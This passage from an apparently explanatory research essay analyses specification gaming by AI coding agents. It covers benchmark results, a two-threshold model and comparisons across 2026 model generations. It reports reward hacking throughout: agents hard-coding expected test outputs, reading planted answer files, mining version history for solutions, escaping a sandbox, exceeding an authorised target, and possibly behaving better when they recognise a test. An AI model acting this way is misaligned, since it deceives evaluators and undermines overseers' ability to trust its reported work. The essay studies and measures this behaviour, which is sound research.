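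Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

### Why stronger models can show smaller gaps

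*SpecBench* defines gaming as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check each required feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features without adding new requirements. The 30 tasks range from a small program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000 lines of code.

An agent can do much better on visible tests than on hidden ones without intending to cheat. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the results, and the pieces did not share the information needed to work together. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Such failures were common, and deliberate exploits were rare.

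One of those exploits occurred in a task to build a compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. The agent stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

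The gap also grew with the size of the task. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 to 9 points but raised the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

Both trends could hold for the same two models. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both pass every visible test, but the weak one passes 40 percent of the hidden tests and the strong one passes 90 percent. The gap between visible and hidden scores falls from 60 points to 10 because the strong model builds better software. If the strong model is also more likely to write an incorrect program to satisfy a faulty test, it will game more in the programming settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

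### Varying the difficulty of the task and the hack

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied how hard it was to solve a task separately from how hard it was to cheat. They adapted text games so that software could detect cheating. In Wordle, for example, the player guesses a five-letter word, but the model could also explore a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Reading that file counted as a hack. The game's code also had a bug that filled in the missing letters of a short guess with the correct ones.

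The harder versions of the games allowed two guesses in Wordle instead of six, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Across five models, hack rates generally rose with difficulty, though each combination of model, game and difficulty had only 10 runs.

They then kept Wordle the same and made the answer file harder to reach. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many others, with the key in a separate folder. Hack rates fell as the hack became harder. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and in none of the runs at harder levels. At the next level, both models could have found the file with a single command, so they probably did not look for it.

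A broader test of 12 models on 21 games reported how often each model hacked and how often it won games in which it did not hack. The correlation between the two averages is only about 0.33, and it falls to 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. Skill at the games is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model hacks. Some hacks may also have been accidental, since a model can open a file while exploring and a weak player can trigger a bug by mistake.

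### Two thresholds for gaming

These results suggest that specification gaming depends on two capability thresholds, one for finding the exploit and one for solving the task honestly. Gaming should be most common in models between the two, because weaker models cannot find the exploit and stronger models have less need of it.

As a simple version, let a be the probability that a model can find and carry out the exploit, and s the probability that it can solve the task honestly. Let w be its propensity to game, the probability that it uses an available exploit when it has no honest solution. If the two abilities are independent,

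gaming rate = w · a · (1 − s).

Both abilities should rise with general capability c. If E is the difficulty of the exploit and T the difficulty of the task, we can write

a = 1/(1 + e^(E − c)) and s = 1/(1 + e^(T − c)).

Each probability is one half when capability equals the difficulty. The following rates assume w = 1.

| Capability, c | Easy exploit, moderate task (E = 0, T = 4) | Easy exploit, hard task (E = 0, T = 8) | Harder exploit, moderate task (E = 4, T = 4) |
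|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% | 10% |
| 4 | 49% | 96% | 25% |
| 8 | 2% | 50% | 2% |

Harder tasks raise the rate of gaming and harder exploits lower it, as Roth, Samanta and colleagues found. With w fixed, the rate peaks halfway between E and T. Gaming will therefore rise with capability in a study that tests only models below the peak, and fall in one that tests only models above it. *SpecBench* resembles the second case, because nearly every model could satisfy the visible tests and the models differed in how close they came to a real solution.

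This peak differs from the one in the claim about capacity. Its position depends on the exploit and the task, and random-label capacity measures neither. A benchmark with many tasks would also average over many peaks, which could produce a smooth curve.

The upper threshold disappears in some cases. If a task has no honest solution, s is zero and greater capability cannot reduce gaming by this route. If gaming scores higher than honest work, as it did in CoastRunners, a model that can do both may still game. A scarcity of legitimate rewards during training can have a similar effect to a high T. Extra capability also makes manipulation more attractive in the equilibrium model of an agent with limited effort.

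A repaired benchmark task gives direct evidence that models can pass the first threshold well before the second. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a task in which agents had to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models completed it by downloading an existing description. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

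The account is less successful at explaining when models cheat within a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted solutions and tests in 89 programming and computer-administration tasks. Models again hacked more on harder tasks, but half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run. A model that cheated only after its honest attempts had failed would usually cheat later. Some models may judge early that a task is difficult, or read useful files as soon as they find them.

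Researchers could test the account by measuring a and s separately. They would measure a by asking each model to use the exploit, and s by removing the exploit and recording how often the model solves the task. If the two rates predicted gaming on new tasks, researchers could estimate w from the remaining differences between models.

### Model generations in 2026

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI also compared successive models on existing benchmarks. They used language models to check successful runs for violations. A run counted as a violation only if it showed a way of cheating, evidence of intent, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In a check on 39 runs, two people agreed on the label for 31, and the automatic procedure gave the same label for all 31.

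| Benchmark and developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | September 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Each percentage is the share of passed tasks with at least one violation. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents make changes to real software projects, and most violations involved finding the official solution in the project's version history. GPT-6 Astra's zero on that benchmark is based on 96 tasks, so a true rate of up to about 4 percent is plausible.

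The data do not show that capability caused the rise and fall in cheating, although the pattern resembles the peak in the two-threshold account. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have failed several tasks that it might have passed by cheating, which suggests that it had a lower propensity to cheat or less access to the solutions. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on only four. Greater ability in Fable 5.1 could explain some of that difference, but Fable 5 may also have cheated on tasks that it could have solved without cheating.

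Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They used existing runs, and access to the internet and to version histories differed between groups of runs. By contrast, Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, compared scores under standard and stricter conditions and found more hacking in newer models in general, though no such increase in GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort fell from 91 to 82 percent under the stricter conditions.

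*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that, even after the September releases, nearly every model it tested tried to find existing answers to hard programming problems. The researchers had removed the obvious routes, but models searched deleted parts of the version history and looked for newer copies of the software. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer. They did not test GPT models, so the finding does not contradict the zero for GPT-6 Astra.

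### Separating capability from training and mitigation

Tasks without an honest solution help isolate a model's propensity to game, because a more capable model cannot avoid gaming by solving them. Anthropic reported a large jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. But according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, the hack rate on impossible programming problems fell from 45 to 37.5 percent. When the models were told not to hack, the rate was 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's greater ability to write correct programs cannot explain either difference, although the model may have been better at recognising that the problems were impossible.

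OpenAI reports a larger change on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given difficult or impossible tasks. It built the test after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified how this test relates to the model's training. It also warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

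Flaws in the training tasks also affect specification gaming. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model cheated successfully in reinforcement learning at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But some of its computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic removed the flawed tasks from later training runs. If the next model cheats less on computer-use tasks, this repair may be the reason.

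Changing the prompt can greatly change how often the same model hacks. On tasks from Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 34.5 percent of runs with the original prompt. The rate was 15.9 percent with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and zero with an instruction not to open solution or test files. But the general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7 to 59.8 percent.

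### Why these comparisons cannot locate a capacity threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the number of weights or training examples for these models, so outside researchers cannot calculate a load. Even with both numbers, they would have only a few releases from each company to compare, and each release changes the data, training method and safeguards at once.

The tests also change between releases. While an outside partner was evaluating Fable 5.1, the model used a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. The partner found that Fable 5 had done the same, and the partner then fixed the flaw. Opus 5 was tested only after the fix, so Anthropic has no evidence of what it would have done before. Repairs can also be incomplete. In one of several tasks they repaired, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the answer in the version history, but another copy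 remained and was read in one of seven new attempts.

Different benchmarks rank the same models differently. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four models on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, all four hacked in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, another programming test, none exceeded 2 percent. GLM-5.2 hacked the most on the test with planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench. A critical capability estimated from one benchmark would not carry over to the others.

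Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model mention that it might be under evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and companies often publish only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken recognition inside Mythos 5.1. Measured gaming could therefore fall between generations partly because newer models are better at recognising tests.

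Gaming can also distort the measure of capability. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) estimates the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is unreliable because, as The Decoder notes, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. On a graph of gaming against capability, the model could appear at either estimate, depending on how the evaluators scored the gaming.
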